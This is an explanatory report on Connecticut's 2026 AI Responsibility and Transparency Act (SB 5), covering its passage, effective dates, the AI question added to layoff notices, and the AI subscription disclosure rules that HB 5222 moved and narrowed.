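# Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act (SB 5): what took effect in October 2026 and what follows to January 2028

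## What the act is, how it passed, and when each duty begins

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (the CART Act, or SB 5 after its bill number) is a US state law on artificial intelligence and online safety. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it on May 27, 2026. Its first duties for private firms began on October 1, 2026. More follow in 2027, and rules for social media platforms with users under 18 start on January 1, 2028.

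The official text is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Public Act 26-15, which has 39 sections over 74 pages. One section deals with firms that sell AI by subscription. Another protects employees who report catastrophic risks at "frontier developers", the companies that train the very largest AI models. Others cover companion chatbots, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or dismiss, the marking of AI-generated images and sound, layoff notices, and the personalised feeds that platforms show to minors. The act has no central rule for AI. These subjects take up 16 sections, and the other 23 mostly concern the state's own agencies, schools, training courses and studies.

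Three of these parts, on subscriptions, companion chatbots and layoff notices, share a broad definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content, decisions or predictions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Almost any modern software with a learned component would fit. The other four parts use their own definitions, and two of them set size thresholds. The image-marking requirement applies only above one million monthly users, and some of the duties on frontier developers apply only above $500 million in annual revenue.

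### The title and the name

SB 5 had the title "online safety" before it had most of its online safety content, and the title is an odd one for a law about hiring software and layoffs. The General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, received the bill on February 4, 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history includes a statement of purpose from an earlier version, and that statement is almost entirely about AI. It mentions AI companions but not social media feeds, which fit the title best and which lawmakers added later. The legislature's records include no reason for the title, though one this broad was obviously useful because it could cover whatever lawmakers added by amendment.

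The bill got the CART name only at the end of its passage through the legislature. When the Senate passed it on April 21, its main author, State Senator James Maroney, still called it "An Act Concerning Online Safety" in his announcement, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). On May 1, the day of the House vote, the non-profit news site CT Mirror reported that the bill had been renamed the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act. The legislature's AI Caucus, which Maroney co-chairs with Representative Hubert Delany, used the short form the same day in Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026).

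The name appears nowhere in the text of the act. Attorney General William Tong's office has since written in *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) that SB 5 "established" the CART Act, which makes a political label sound like a statutory one. Not all lawyers use the name. The law firm BCLP prefers "Online Safety Act" in its *Connecticut's Online Safety Act*. The best way to find the law in official records is by its number, Public Act 26-15.

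### Three attempts at an AI law

Maroney, a Democrat from Milford and co-chair of the General Law Committee, had tried twice before, with more ambitious bills in 2024 and 2025. According to Pluribus News, both were comprehensive regulations against algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that treat people worse because of a trait such as race or sex) in high-risk settings such as employment, healthcare and housing. The Senate passed both bills, but Lamont threatened to veto them and neither became law. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, he worried that broad regulation could drive businesses out of the state.

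Maroney bargained hard over the 2025 bill, SB 2, negotiating and revising it for much of the day of the Senate vote. Government Technology reported that it passed 32-4 shortly before midnight. Lamont was still sceptical early the next morning and more amenable by the end of the morning, but that did not last. He kept his veto threat, and the House declined to take up the bill.

On January 28, 2026, Lamont and Tong announced plans for a law on young people's use of social media (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation*, 2026). House Bill 5037, which Lamont backed, would generally have required platforms to check a user's age, and get a parent's permission if the user was a minor, before showing a personalised feed (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Lamont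 also backed Senate Bill 86. Maroney put parts of both bills into SB 5, including the social media rules, rules on chatbots, and a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which firms can test new products under lighter regulation. A provision on automated employment decisions came from a separate bill that the labour committee had already approved.

This tied the governor's priorities to Maroney's. CT Mirror wrote that the late amendments seemed designed to win Lamont's support, and the House was willing to hold a vote once he and Maroney had a deal. Tong had also announced his support in the first days of the session. Lamont's own reason, given in WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026), was that he had realised how little the federal government and the social media companies were doing.

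The bargain probably explains more than the change of heart, but the contents of the bill had changed too. By the time of the Senate vote, SB 5 was nearly as broad as the 2025 bill that Lamont had stopped, but it no longer included the general framework for high-risk AI. *SB 5 in Five*, an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, contrasts that framework with the new law's separate, targeted duties. For example, employers must disclose their use of the software but need not carry out risk assessments, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), who advise businesses at the law firm Holland & Knight, point out. They also note that the act does not deal with "algorithmic discrimination" as a category.

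The final act also omits several proposals from earlier in the 2026 session. Three appear in the statement of purpose in the bill history: an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office with its own director, a Connecticut Technology Advisory Board, and a ban on using AI to modify or impair collective bargaining agreements. The act also leaves out a proposed set of "safe harbor" programmes. The closest remaining provision is a pilot in which outside organisations check AI models against safety standards.

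The Senate debated the bill for hours on April 21. That afternoon Maroney had introduced a strike-all amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill, and Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican, complained that it was the third or fourth in about a day. Stephen Harding, the Republican leader in the Senate, argued that the federal government should regulate a technology that changes so quickly. The Senate passed the bill 32-4, the same margin as in 2025. The House passed it 131-17 on May 1 after three hours of debate. Several Republicans spoke in favour, but Representative Bill Buckbee, a Republican from New Milford, said that the protections for children felt more like theatre. Because the House adopted the Senate's amendment without changes, the bill did not have to go back to the Senate.

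### The date of signing

The governor signed the act on May 27, 2026. That date appears at the end of the act, under the heading "Governor's Action", and in the legislature's bill history. Published accounts give at least four dates for the signature.

Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, a law firm's alert, gives June 2 as the signing date, but that was the day of a public ceremony at the Hartford Applied AI Center. The mistake is understandable, because the invitation, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), said Lamont would sign the bill into law there. Lamont's own announcement that day, the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), said more carefully that he "has signed" it.

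Marmor and colleagues give May 29, a Friday, as the signing date. Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules* reports that Lamont signed SB 4, a separate privacy law, on a Friday soon after SB 5, so the two laws may have been confused. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act concerning online safety* gives May 11, but that is when the bill received its public act number. It did not reach the governor until May 14.

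The difference matters little to businesses. Five sections took effect "from passage", which in Connecticut means the day the governor signs the act, and all five concern studies, planning and appointments within the state.

A later act of the same session could have changed some of the wording before October. SB 4 is the obvious one to check because it became law within days and covers related subjects. The Connecticut Attorney General's office described both laws in its September guidance. It mentioned changes that SB 4 made to the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data, but none to SB 5. That is some evidence that SB 5 stands as Lamont signed it, but a press release is not the official text. A firm with money at stake on an exact date would still need to check the current text of the section concerned.

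### How a breach becomes an unfair trade practice

Most of the act's duties on businesses are enforced through an older law, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce without listing them all. Ordinarily, whoever brings a CUTPA case has to persuade a court that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The legislature removed that step for the act's rules on AI subscriptions, AI companions, employment software, the marking of AI-generated content and social media feeds by declaring that breaking them counts as an unfair or deceptive practice. If a company sells an AI subscription without the written notice the act requires, for example, the Attorney General has to prove that the notice was missing, but not that its absence was unfair or deceived anyone. The existing CUTPA powers then apply, so the legislature did not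 have to write a new enforcement system for each rule. In most of these sections, lawmakers excluded the CUTPA provision that lets injured people bring their own lawsuits, which leaves the Attorney General as the only enforcer.

### The timetable

Each section of the act opens with its effective date, and some sections contain further deadlines. The table lists both through March 2028. New Connecticut laws usually take effect on October 1, which partly explains why so many of the dates fall on that day.

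| Date | What starts or falls due | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 (passage) | Science fellows for legislative leaders; AI in the state's economic plan; a University of Connecticut study of AI and jobs; a health competition using state data; a technology fellow for the Attorney General | 16, 28, 29, 32, 35 |
| July 1, 2026 | Legal basis for the Connecticut AI Academy, which will offer online courses; a working group on AI policy; changes to school subjects, teacher training and technology funds; cooperation between universities | 17, 18, 23–25, 27, 31, 34 |
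| October 1, 2026 | Notices to AI subscribers; protection for employees of frontier developers; marking of AI-generated content; AI disclosure with layoff notices; no defence to a discrimination complaint in the use of employment software; limits on state agencies' use of AI; formal start of the other sections on employment software | 1, 2, 7–15, 26, 30, 37, 38 |
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for setting up the AI Academy; first yearly inventory of state AI systems under the new rules | 17, 37 |
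| January 1, 2027 | Rules for AI companions; anonymous reporting channels at large frontier developers; state publicity for the AI Academy; reports from the science fellows and the University of Connecticut | 2, 4–6, 16, 19–22, 29 |
| February 1, 2027 | Report of the AI working group | 18 |
| July 1, 2027 | Planning for a regulatory sandbox; pilot of independent checks on AI models; new duties to publish state data for AI use; deadline for new AI training programmes | 3, 24, 33, 36 |
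| October 1, 2027 | Notice and information duties for employment software deployed from this day on | 8–10 |
| December 31, 2027 | Last day on which a breach of the employment software rules can qualify for the 60-day cure period | 12 |
| January 1, 2028 | Rules for personalised social media feeds; recommendations on the sandbox; review of state data for AI use | 3, 36, 39 |
| March 1, 2028 | First yearly figures from social media platforms | 39 |

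Fifteen of the act's 39 sections took effect on October 1, 2026, more than on any other date, but the change for most private firms was smaller than that number suggests. Four sets of duties began: subscription notices, marking of AI-generated content, protections for employees at frontier developers, and layoff disclosure. Employers also lost a possible argument in discrimination cases. The rules on AI companions and social media, which took up much of the public debate, had not yet taken effect.

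The first reporting deadline looks like an oversight. Platforms must publish their first figures by March 1, 2028, covering the preceding calendar year, 2027. But the section was not yet in force that year, so platforms did not have to ask parents for consent or apply the default settings that the figures are supposed to cover. The first useful figures should come in March 2029.

A few dates fall after the end of the table. The state must evaluate the pilot of independent checks by the end of 2028, and a report is due in January 2029. The Attorney General's fellowship scheme ends in June 2029, and the pilot ends in June 2030.

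### Effective dates and the start of duties

A section comes into force on its effective date, but a duty in it can begin later if the wording ties that duty to a later event. Readers who look only at each section's effective date will misdate the employment rules by a year.

Sections 8 to 10 took effect on October 1, 2026, but nobody can violate them during their first year. Section 8 requires the developer of an automated employment tool to give information to the deployer, the firm that uses it. It applies only where the tool "is deployed in the state on or after October 1, 2027". Sections 9 and 10 require deployers to tell employees and job applicants about such tools, and they cover a deployer who deploys one on or after that same date.

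Bringing a rule into force before anyone has to comply with it has practical uses. Section 7, which defines an automated employment tool, had to be in force by October 2026 because sections 13 and 14 rely on its definition. Those two sections, which applied immediately, amend the state's anti-discrimination law so that employers cannot use their reliance on such a tool as a defense. The early date also gives developers and deployers time to settle their contracts, since section 8 lets a developer agree to take over the deployer's duties.

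The delay also shortens the time in which firms can benefit from the cure period. Under section 12, the Attorney General may give a firm 60 days to fix a breach before suing, if the breach occurs on or before December 31, 2027. That deadline is 15 months after the effective date but only three months after a breach first becomes possible.

Section 2 has a similar but shorter gap. It took effect on October 1, 2026, but large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up a channel for anonymous reports. The rules on AI companions take effect and begin to bind on the same day, January 1, 2027.

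Marmor and colleagues correctly say that the act phases in from October 1, 2026, and that its employment duties apply to systems deployed from October 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2027 for the employment duties but, a few paragraphs later, gives 2026 for when "these requirements take effect". Both dates are correct in a sense, but readers can't tell how they fit together.

On September 16, 2026, Connecticut Attorney General Tong's office advised consumers that they would have additional rights "beginning October 1, 2026" under several new laws, including those on AI. The release lists seven rights and requirements under the CART Act without separate dates, which is misleading because six of them start later. Five concern chatbots and children, including parental controls, a protocol for signs of self-harm and a ban on romantic interactions. These come from sections 5 and 6 and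 start on January 1, 2027. The sixth requires employers to give written notice when they use AI in decisions about staff, and applies to tools deployed from October 1, 2027. The seventh, on discrimination, does start on October 1, 2026, but discrimination at work was already illegal, and the change was to remove a defence.

Tong's release does not state that each item begins in October, and a careful reader could treat its opening line as a general introduction. But its list for SB 4 notes that data brokers have until January 1, 2027 to register, so a reader could reasonably assume that items without a date start on October 1. The release also omits all four duties on businesses that did begin that day.

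Bunnell (2026), in *New AI regulation law goes into effect Oct. 1*, also reported in the University of Connecticut's student newspaper, on the eve of the change, that a law regulating AI and chatbots was about to take effect. The rules for AI companions did not begin until three months later, in January 2027. A parent who complained in the autumn of 2026 about a chatbot's behaviour towards a child would have had to rely on older law, such as CUTPA's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

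## Layoff notices that must say whether AI was involved

Since October 1, 2026, employers that notify Connecticut's Labor Department of a mass layoff or plant closing under federal law have also had to say whether the job cuts are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". Section 26 of the act requires employers to disclose this to the department, but not to the workers. From October 2027, a different part of the act will require notices to individual workers when software helps an employer decide whom to dismiss.

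### Who has to file a notice

The federal law is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act, which gives workers and towns some time to prepare for large job losses. As the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page explains, it applies to employers with 100 or more full-time workers, and they must give 60 days' notice. Any of these events within a 30-day period triggers it:

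- The employer closes a facility or an operating unit, and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs.
- Between 50 and 499 full-time workers lose their jobs at one site, and they make up at least 33% of the workforce there.
- 500 or more full-time workers lose their jobs at one site, whatever their share of the workforce.

Smaller layoffs within a 90-day period can also count together, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. The notice goes to the chief elected official of the town or city, to the Labor Department, and to the workers' union, or to each affected worker if there is no union.

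Section 26 applies only to employers that file such a notice, so it excludes any layoff the WARN Act does not cover. A firm with 90 workers could replace all of them with software and would not have to tell the state. A firm with 1,000 full-time workers at one site could dismiss 300 of them at once without filing, because 300 is less than a third of the site and fewer than 500. An employer that filed on September 30, 2026, for a layoff at the end of November also did not have to answer the AI question.

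### An example: a call centre with a chatbot and falling sales

Suppose a Connecticut retailer with 400 full-time workers closes its call centre on March 1, 2027 and lays off all 120 people who work there. A year earlier it introduced a customer service chatbot, which now handles 40% of enquiries. Sales have also fallen, and customers call less often. The retailer's notice is due by December 31, 2026.

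The retailer must file a notice and say whether AI was involved, because it is large enough and the closure eliminates 120 jobs, well above the threshold of 50. A chatbot of this kind meets the act's broad definition of AI. Arguing that the chatbot was only a menu of scripted replies would not help the retailer much, because such a menu would probably still be "another technological change".

The weak sales make the answer less certain. "Related to" normally means a fairly loose connection, and on that reading the retailer should answer yes, because the chatbot took over a large part of the centre's work. *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* (National Law Review, 2026), an alert for employers, supports this reading, advising that employers must disclose whether technology was "a contributing factor". But *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026), an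 article for human resources staff, describes the question as whether the layoffs are "the result of" AI or another technological change. On that reading, the retailer could answer no if it believed that falling sales alone would have closed the centre. The act's wording fits the first reading better, but the legislature did not define "related to" or set a minimum contribution, and no court or agency has to accept a law firm's interpretation.

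The example is harder if the retailer moved its calls to an outside contractor that uses a chatbot, because that may not be "the employer's use" of AI. If sales fell because customers prefer a rival's AI shopping assistant, the layoffs would have a lot to do with AI, but not with AI that the retailer uses. The phrase "another technological change" can be read to cover changes elsewhere in the market, or only technology that the employer itself has adopted.

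The duty may also cover AI that selects people for dismissal. According to the National Law Review alert, the duty is "not limited to" this use, which implies that it is included. If so, a retailer that cut half its call centre purely because of weak sales, but used an AI tool to rank the staff, might have to say that AI was involved. That would be odd, because most people will take the rule to be about machines replacing workers.

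Even a truthful yes would not show the state how many of the 120 jobs the chatbot replaced. It also would not show whether the technology was AI, because the act covers AI and every other technology in one question. The Labor Commissioner could fix much of this, since the act lets the commissioner decide the "form and manner" of the answer. A form could, for example, have separate boxes for AI and other technology, and a space for the number of jobs. But Section 26 sets no penalty for a false or missing answer, and a form could not add one. Unlike the act's rules on AI subscriptions, the section also does not make a breach an unfair trade practice.

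### The missing form and the first layoffs

In late November 2026, eight weeks after the duty began, the Labor Department's WARN page did not mention AI and had no form for stating whether it was involved. Its instructions called for a signed letter with the site's address, the dates, the number of workers and a contact person. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*, a copy of the page from November 2025, listed the same contents. The department may have instructed employers in some other way, but a firm that relied on this page would not have learned of the new duty.

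The law firm Paul Hastings tells its clients that the WARN notice itself must now include the AI information. This is sensible advice, though the act does not quite require it, because the commissioner could prescribe a separate form. An employer that waits for the commissioner's instructions before disclosing anything would be taking a risk, since the duty has been in force since October 1 and does not depend on the commissioner acting first. Including the information in the notice takes only one sentence.

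The first known layoffs since then do not appear to involve AI. In October, the Dutch parent company of bicycle maker Cannondale told the Labor Department that it would close Cannondale's US headquarters in Wilton over the next year (Larkin, *Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143*, 2026). The company is moving its US sales and operations to Santa Cruz, California, where two sister brands are already based (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Cannondale is closing Connecticut offices, moving to California*, 2026). The arts and crafts supplier S&S Worldwide is cutting 70 jobs in Colchester and cited business circumstances (WLAD, *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts*).

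These cases total 213 jobs. The news reports give each company's general explanation but not its answer to the AI question, if it gave one. A "business circumstances" explanation is consistent with either answer. There is no official count of yes and no answers. The department publishes a list of WARN notices, but section 26 does not require it to publish what employers disclose about AI.

### New York's first year: no employer ticked the box

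New York tried the same idea in 2025. That January, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from employers that file layoff notices. The employment law firm Littler reported that she wanted "real data" on how technology affects workers, but that her proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present it. Since March 2025, employers filing notices have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" played a part. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* describes a second screen where those who tick it specify AI or another technology. Connecticut's wording does not guarantee that notices will distinguish AI from other technology.

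New York's own layoff law also covers smaller cuts than the federal one. It applies to layoffs of at least 25 full-time workers if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or of at least 250 regardless of their share, and generally requires 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). So New York had a better chance of catching AI-related layoffs than Connecticut will have.

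HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by February 2026 and none had ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked publicly about adopting AI. An article in the National Law Review found that still no company had ticked it a little more than a year after the change.

It is hard to believe that none of the 160 companies cut jobs partly because of automation. If only one company in 50 had done so, and every company answered honestly, the chance that all 160 would leave the box empty would be about 4%. The box also covers every kind of automation, including kinds that firms have been buying for decades.

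Employers may also leave the box empty because its meaning is unclear. Published accounts describe it differently: TheWrap refers to layoffs "due to" technology, Gutstein and Uddin to layoffs "related to" it, and the National Law Review article to technology that "contributed to" them. A manager who thinks only of the main cause can leave the box empty in good faith. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, blames the lack of guidance. Until employers know what counts and whether they must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox", he said in an interview for *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Connecticut has so far repeated the mistake of giving too little guidance, and its question is less detailed.

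Employers seem much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks announced US job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These numbers are national, and much of the increase came after New York's first year, so they do not prove that any New York company gave a false answer. But they also come from employers' own explanations. A company may be happy to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient but see no advantage in telling a state agency that AI has led to layoffs.

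### Wider reporting in other states and in Congress

In June 2026, both houses of New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). A firm would have to report even if it had laid nobody off. In August, the sponsors and union leaders urged Hochul to sign the bill (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). They were still waiting on September 4, when FingerLakes1.com published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

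California has a closer equivalent of section 26 in Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. "Causes" suggests a stricter test than Connecticut's "related to". But California's labour agency will have to publish a quarterly summary of these job losses, as Giella reports, and study the effect of AI on hiring.

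US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under their bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would also produce data on retraining and changes in hiring. Neither version has become law. A national report would make Connecticut's figures comparable with those of other states, but it would still depend on employers to say why they had cut jobs.

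### The University of Connecticut study

Section 29 of the act may provide a remedy. It directs the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy to study how AI affects the state's workforce and draw up a strategy in response. The institute's report is due to the legislative committee that handles consumer protection on January 1, 2027.

The institute must work with outside research partners and assess which methods exist for tracking layoffs and displacement linked to AI. It must also look at entry-level jobs, women and under-represented groups, and the data that the Labor Department and other agencies already collect. The work includes scenario planning for different levels of AI adoption. The strategy must then recommend what further data the state should gather, how it should publish regular analyses, and how it should change policies such as retraining to limit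 the harm. State agencies have to cooperate.

Lawmakers chose a way of tracking AI layoffs in section 26 but, a little oddly, told researchers in the same act to find out which ways are available. By the deadline, the institute will have seen at most three months of notices. If the question is poor, the institute can still recommend changes before employers and the department get used to it.

The institute will probably have to recommend other sources as well, because employers' own explanations are a weak way to measure job loss from AI. Many losses never appear in a WARN notice. In July 2026 a nurses' union said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026)). That is too few to require a notice, even under New York's lower thresholds. A firm that stops hiring junior staff doesn't lay off anyone,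 so the notices may not show the entry-level effects that the institute must examine.

The count could also include jobs lost for other reasons. If the retailer in the example answered yes, a simple count would attribute all 120 job losses to technology, even if the chatbot had replaced only 50 people and weak sales accounted for the rest. The total could therefore be too high for the firms that answer yes and still be far too low for the state as a whole. A yes is still useful because an employer has little reason to give one falsely on a state form, and researchers could follow up with the firm and its workers. A low count would be much weaker evidence that AI was eliminating few jobs. To measure AI's effect on employment, the institute would need something like payroll records to compare employment over time at firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that did not.

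## What sellers of AI subscriptions must tell customers

Since October 1, 2026, the makers of widely used generative AI tools, which produce new content such as images or speech, have had to tell Connecticut consumers about the limits of a paid plan before selling or renewing it. The company may not start, renew or take payment for the subscription until the consumer has received this information and then accepted the terms in writing.

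The first section of SB 5 contained a much wider version of this rule, but that version never took effect. The rule in force is section 46 of a different law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), also known as HB 5222.

### How section 1 disappeared

HB 5222 repealed section 1 of SB 5 as soon as Lamont signed it on June 2, the day of the public ceremony for SB 5. SB 5 had become law six days earlier, and section 1 was due to take effect four months later. HB 5222's effect on AI companies was easy to miss because it is a 153-page consumer protection law that also deals with cannabis, juice bars and baby food. The House passed it 145-5 on May 5, four days after giving SB 5 final approval, and the Senate passed it 35-1 the next day (LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026)).

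The repeal leaves 14 sections of SB 5 that took effect on October 1. HB 5222 also replaced section 33, the pilot of independent checks on AI models. The pilot now starts on October 1, 2027, instead of July 1, and ends on March 31, 2031 instead of in June 2030.

The old and new subscription rules require almost the same notices but apply to different firms. Section 1, the old rule, applied to anyone selling consumers a subscription to any product that used AI. Section 46, the new one, applies only to a company that makes a generative AI system with more than one million users a month. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes the two rules as "substantially similar", which is true of the notices but not of the firms that must send them.

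Some legal summaries still describe the old rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing before Lamont signed SB 5, told businesses that they must make the disclosures if they provide AI technology to consumers for any fee. Marmor and colleagues published their alert on the day of the repeal and also mention no size threshold. The publication dates explain both omissions, but a small business that relied on either summary would prepare notices it is not required to give. The official copy of SB 5 still contains section 1 with its October date, so checking it would not reveal the repeal.

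### The first notice

AI companies often sell plans that combine a monthly fee with token allowances, image limits, priority access and a choice of models, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026). (A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, commonly used to measure use.) These features can change quickly when a company releases a new model or runs short of computing capacity, so a customer can end up paying the same price for much less.

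The first notice must give enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy or keep the subscription. It must include two things in particular:

- any limits on quantity or quality that the provider may impose, including limits on tokens, images or transcription, and limits that it may impose in response to the customer's own conduct;
- whether the provider has discretion to limit or remove access to any function, or to reduce its quantity or quality.

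The phrase "may impose" matters here. A provider must disclose a limit that it holds in reserve, even if most customers never reach it.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot plan for $20 a month. Subscribers can send 200 messages a day, but the company may lower the limit to 100 at busy times. A customer signs up on January 5, 2027. In February the company decides to halve both message limits starting March 5, when the customer's plan next renews. Its two notices might contain the following.

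| Subject | First notice, by January 5 | Renewal notice, by March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Message cap | 200 messages a day | 100 messages a day, down from 200 |
| Busy times | We may lower the cap to 100 | We may lower the cap to 50, down from 100 |
| Images | 20 images a day | No change, so no entry required |
| Customer's conduct | We may suspend accounts that send automated messages | No change, so no entry required |
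| Other functions | We may withdraw voice mode or switch you to a less capable model | No change, so no entry required |

Halving the cap doubles the price of each message for a customer who uses the whole allowance. The price is not among the items listed for either notice, but it is clearly information that a reasonable consumer would need before buying. Connecticut's general law on automatic renewals separately requires the company to disclose recurring charges.

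The legislature did not state how precise the notice has to be. If a company has a definite cap, writing only that "usage limits apply and may vary" would probably not be enough, because a customer cannot judge a $20 plan without knowing whether it allows 20 messages a day or 200. It is less clear what a company should write if its limits change from hour to hour with demand. Giving a normal range and a minimum would be safest, but the section requires neither.

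### Acceptance, and what happens if the customer ignores the notice

The customer must send the provider a written notice of acceptance. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) points out that the law does not prescribe a screen, a process or the wording of a button. Ticking a box beside the terms would probably count, since Connecticut law generally treats electronic records as writing. Continuing to use the chatbot after receiving an email would be much weaker evidence of acceptance, because the customer has not written anything.

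If the customer in the example ignores the notice about the halved cap, the company must not renew the plan on March 5 or charge another $20. Under ordinary automatic renewal, the plan continues unless the customer cancels. A company with 10,000 subscribers in Connecticut would lose $60,000 a month if 30% of them did not respond. It could avoid that loss by keeping the old cap for anyone who had not yet accepted the new one.

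It is less clear whether a renewal on unchanged terms needs a new notice and acceptance. Read literally, the section requires both for every renewal, or 12 of each per year on a monthly plan. But a renewal notice only has to list new or changed limits and discretion, so in most months it would have nothing to list. The more sensible reading is that the original notice and acceptance remain valid while the terms stay the same. The wording allows this, because it requires only that the provider "has provided" a notice of the key terms, without specifying when. A cautious company might still want confirmation from the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the rule.

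People who subscribed before October 2026 may benefit least from these disclosure rules. Their next transaction is a renewal, and a renewal notice does not have to list limits that were already in place. A customer who joined in 2025 could therefore receive a notice about one changed limit and never see the full list that a new customer gets. The company must still disclose the "key terms and conditions" to that customer, which may include the existing limits, but the legislature did not define that phrase.

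### A change in the middle of a term

If the company lowers the cap to 100 for two hours on a busy evening in January, it doesn't need to give a new notice, because the customer accepted that possibility at the start.

If the company instead halves the cap permanently on January 20, the rule is surprisingly weak. The duties in section 46 apply when a company starts a subscription, renews one or takes payment for one, and the section doesn't require a notice on the day of a change in between. For a change during a term, the company's main obligation is to have disclosed in the first notice that it had discretion to make the change, although PYMNTS writes that the law places new obligations on providers that change usage limits or features after customers sign up.

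A customer on a monthly plan would wait only until February 5 for a renewal notice, but one on an annual plan could wait more than 11 months and might not get a notice even then. A renewal notice must cover limits that applied in the previous term "but have been modified" for the new one. The company could argue that it has modified nothing, because the cap was already 100 at the end of the old term and stays at 100 in the new one. The better reading is to compare the new cap with the one the customer accepted, since otherwise a company could avoid the notice by making every change the day before renewal. But the act doesn't settle the point, and a court could read it differently.

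A company could also write its contract so that the subscription continues until the customer cancels, with no separate terms and therefore, arguably, no renewals. The state's automatic-renewal law expressly addresses such contracts, but section 46 does not. A court might well treat each monthly payment as a renewal anyway.

Companies therefore have a reason to claim very broad discretion in the first notice. A statement that the provider "may change any limit at any time" is true but not very useful to a customer. If a company cut the cap without having claimed this discretion, the customer might have a claim for breach of contract, and the omission from the first notice could itself be a violation.

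### Which subscriptions count

Section 1 of SB 5 covered "artificial intelligence technology", which it defined as any computer system, application or other product that uses AI. A film streaming service that recommends what to watch would have qualified, as would antivirus software that learns to spot threats and a fitness app that predicts how quickly a runner will recover. An ordinary gym membership probably would not have, unless the gym bundled it with such an app. The section set no minimum size, so a recipe app with 500 subscribers would have needed written acceptance from each of its Connecticut customers.

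Section 46 excludes nearly all of these because the product must use machine learning to generate images, audio or video, and recommending an existing film does not do that. But a streaming service could be covered if it added generative features. For example, if a music service with several million users offered an AI presenter that talks between songs only to paying subscribers, it would be selling access to a system that generates audio. A photo editor with its own image generator would be in a similar position. It is not clear whether the million users must use the generative feature or only the product that contains it.

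The list of outputs oddly omits text, even though the rule mentions tokens. Lawmakers probably borrowed the definition from section 15 of SB 5, which has identical wording but deals only with marking AI-generated images, audio and video. The second half of the definition adds "any system utilizing deep learning, natural language processing" or similar techniques. If that phrase stands alone, it covers text-only chatbots, but also film recommendations and almost everything else that the legislature had just removed. If it only gives examples of systems that generate images, audio or video, text-only chatbots fall outside the definition. The second reading better fits the narrower purpose of HB 5222. The choice of reading makes little difference for many of the best-known chatbots, because they can also produce images or speech.

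The threshold of one million users a month presumably counts users everywhere, because the section does not limit it to Connecticut, which has only about 3.7 million residents. People on a free version should count too, since the section refers to users, not subscribers. A company with 1.2 million free users and 20,000 paying ones would then have to send notices to its paying users who are Connecticut consumers.

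The provider must also have created the system. A phone company that bundles another firm's chatbot with its mobile plans does not meet this condition. If the chatbot's creator has no subscription agreement with the phone company's customers, neither firm would owe them a notice. An app that puts its own interface on another company's model is harder to classify, because the app itself might count as a generative AI system.

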